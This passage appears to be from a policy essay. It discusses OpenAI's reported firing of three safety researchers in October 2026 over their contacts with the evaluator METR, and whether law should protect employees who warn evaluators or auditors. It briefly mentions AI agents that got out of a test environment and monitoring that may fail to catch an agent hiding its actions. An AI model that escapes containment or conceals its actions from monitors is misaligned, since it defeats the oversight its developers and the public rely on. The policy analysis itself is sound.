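OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Nolan reported that the company first said they had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". The researchers published a letter about the firings on 8 October. OpenAI replied the next day that there had been a "breach of trust" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

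Each of the three gives a different account. Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, says someone told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says no one told him which messages were at fault or put anything in writing. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job.

Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. He gave a similar account in a public post that NPR quoted, writing that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, and called the stated reasons a pretext. According to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

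Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had needed access to the inbox for earlier work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards. It isn't clear whether she read any emails once her work no longer required it. If she is right about the IT department, OpenAI left an unnecessary permission in place after an employee asked to have it removed. The hypothetical engineer's lab has a larger version of the same problem.

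OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problems went beyond their work with the outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company doesn't fire people for raising concerns and "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continued dialogue with outside researchers.

According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A plan of how a lab's systems connect would help a thief find a way to the model weights, so the company would have a good reason to restrict it. But an investigator studying how AI agents got out of a test environment has to understand what the environment was connected to, so a technical contact might reasonably think that METR needed that explanation.

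The public still doesn't know exactly what the researchers shared, whether OpenAI had approved any of it, or whether it would have helped an attacker. OpenAI hasn't named the outside organisation, and METR declined to comment on the firings. OpenAI can't publish sensitive details to settle the argument, but it could have given each researcher a written explanation in private. Korbak says it gave him none.

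Congressman Greg Casar said that the company appeared to be firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had no firm opinion on the dismissals, but wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosure to outside AI safety organisations and that it "probably shouldn't be" protected. He added that this didn't make the firings right.

Bullock's view of the law matches the lists of recipients in SB 53 and the Senate bill, but the three researchers wouldn't necessarily lose in court. If one of them had also warned a manager about a catastrophic risk and could show that this contributed to the firing, SB 53 would require OpenAI to prove that it would have fired that person anyway. Nobody has reported whether any of them gave such a warning. Without one, a court might never consider whether OpenAI's reasons were good.

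### Should the law protect a warning to an evaluator?

The strongest argument for extending protection is that the authorities on the list may not understand the warning. An attorney general's office can hire an auditor to count accounts, but it would struggle to judge whether a lab's monitoring can catch an AI agent that hides what it is doing. METR has people who can judge this, and some of them already work inside Anthropic. Under current law, an employee who takes the concern to the person best able to check it may lose the protection they would have had if they had reported it to a less informed official.

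Uncertainty also makes evaluations worse. If staff don't know what they may tell an evaluator, their safest course is to answer only the question asked, and an evaluator who doesn't already know where to look may never find the problem.

Bullock's doubt is sensible if the protection covers any organisation that describes itself as working on AI safety. Such groups vary greatly in how well they can protect secrets, and METR itself has reported two security near-misses. Officials can leak too, but a lab would have little control over how many private groups received its network plans, and might respond by telling its own staff less.

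A broad rule could also reduce evaluators' current access, which labs mostly grant voluntarily. If any employee could legally pass secrets to any evaluator the lab invited, some labs would invite fewer evaluators or keep them away from staff.

A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. It could protect an employee who tells an evaluator already working at the lab, or a legally required auditor, that a serious weakness exists, its general type, when managers learned of it and what they decided. It wouldn't cover disclosing account names, network plans or working methods. The evaluator would have to ask the lab for those and could report a refusal to the authorities.

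Illinois's audits are a good place to try this. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the lab must give its auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions. An employee who tells the auditor which records to request exposes little that the auditor couldn't already demand. The lab's interest in secrecy is therefore weak, and its remaining reason to control what employees tell the auditor is mostly to control what the auditor finds.

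Some cases would remain difficult, such as the statement "The test environment can reach the open internet." It describes a class of weakness, but an attacker could use it, and an evaluator may need a diagram to see why it matters. The rule would protect a person who told the evaluator this in confidence, but the lab would decide whether to share the diagram. The rule would have protected Korbak if he had told METR that OpenAI had overlooked important records, but not if he had sent a plan of the infrastructure without permission. There is no public evidence that he did either.

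A lab could adopt most of this rule without waiting for a legislature, just as Dropbox voluntarily promised not to sue researchers. It could name the evaluators that staff may approach, list the subjects they may discuss, and promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. The promise would be weaker than a law because the lab would judge its own compliance. But employees could read the rules before speaking, and a company that fired someone for breaking them would have to identify the rule that person broke.
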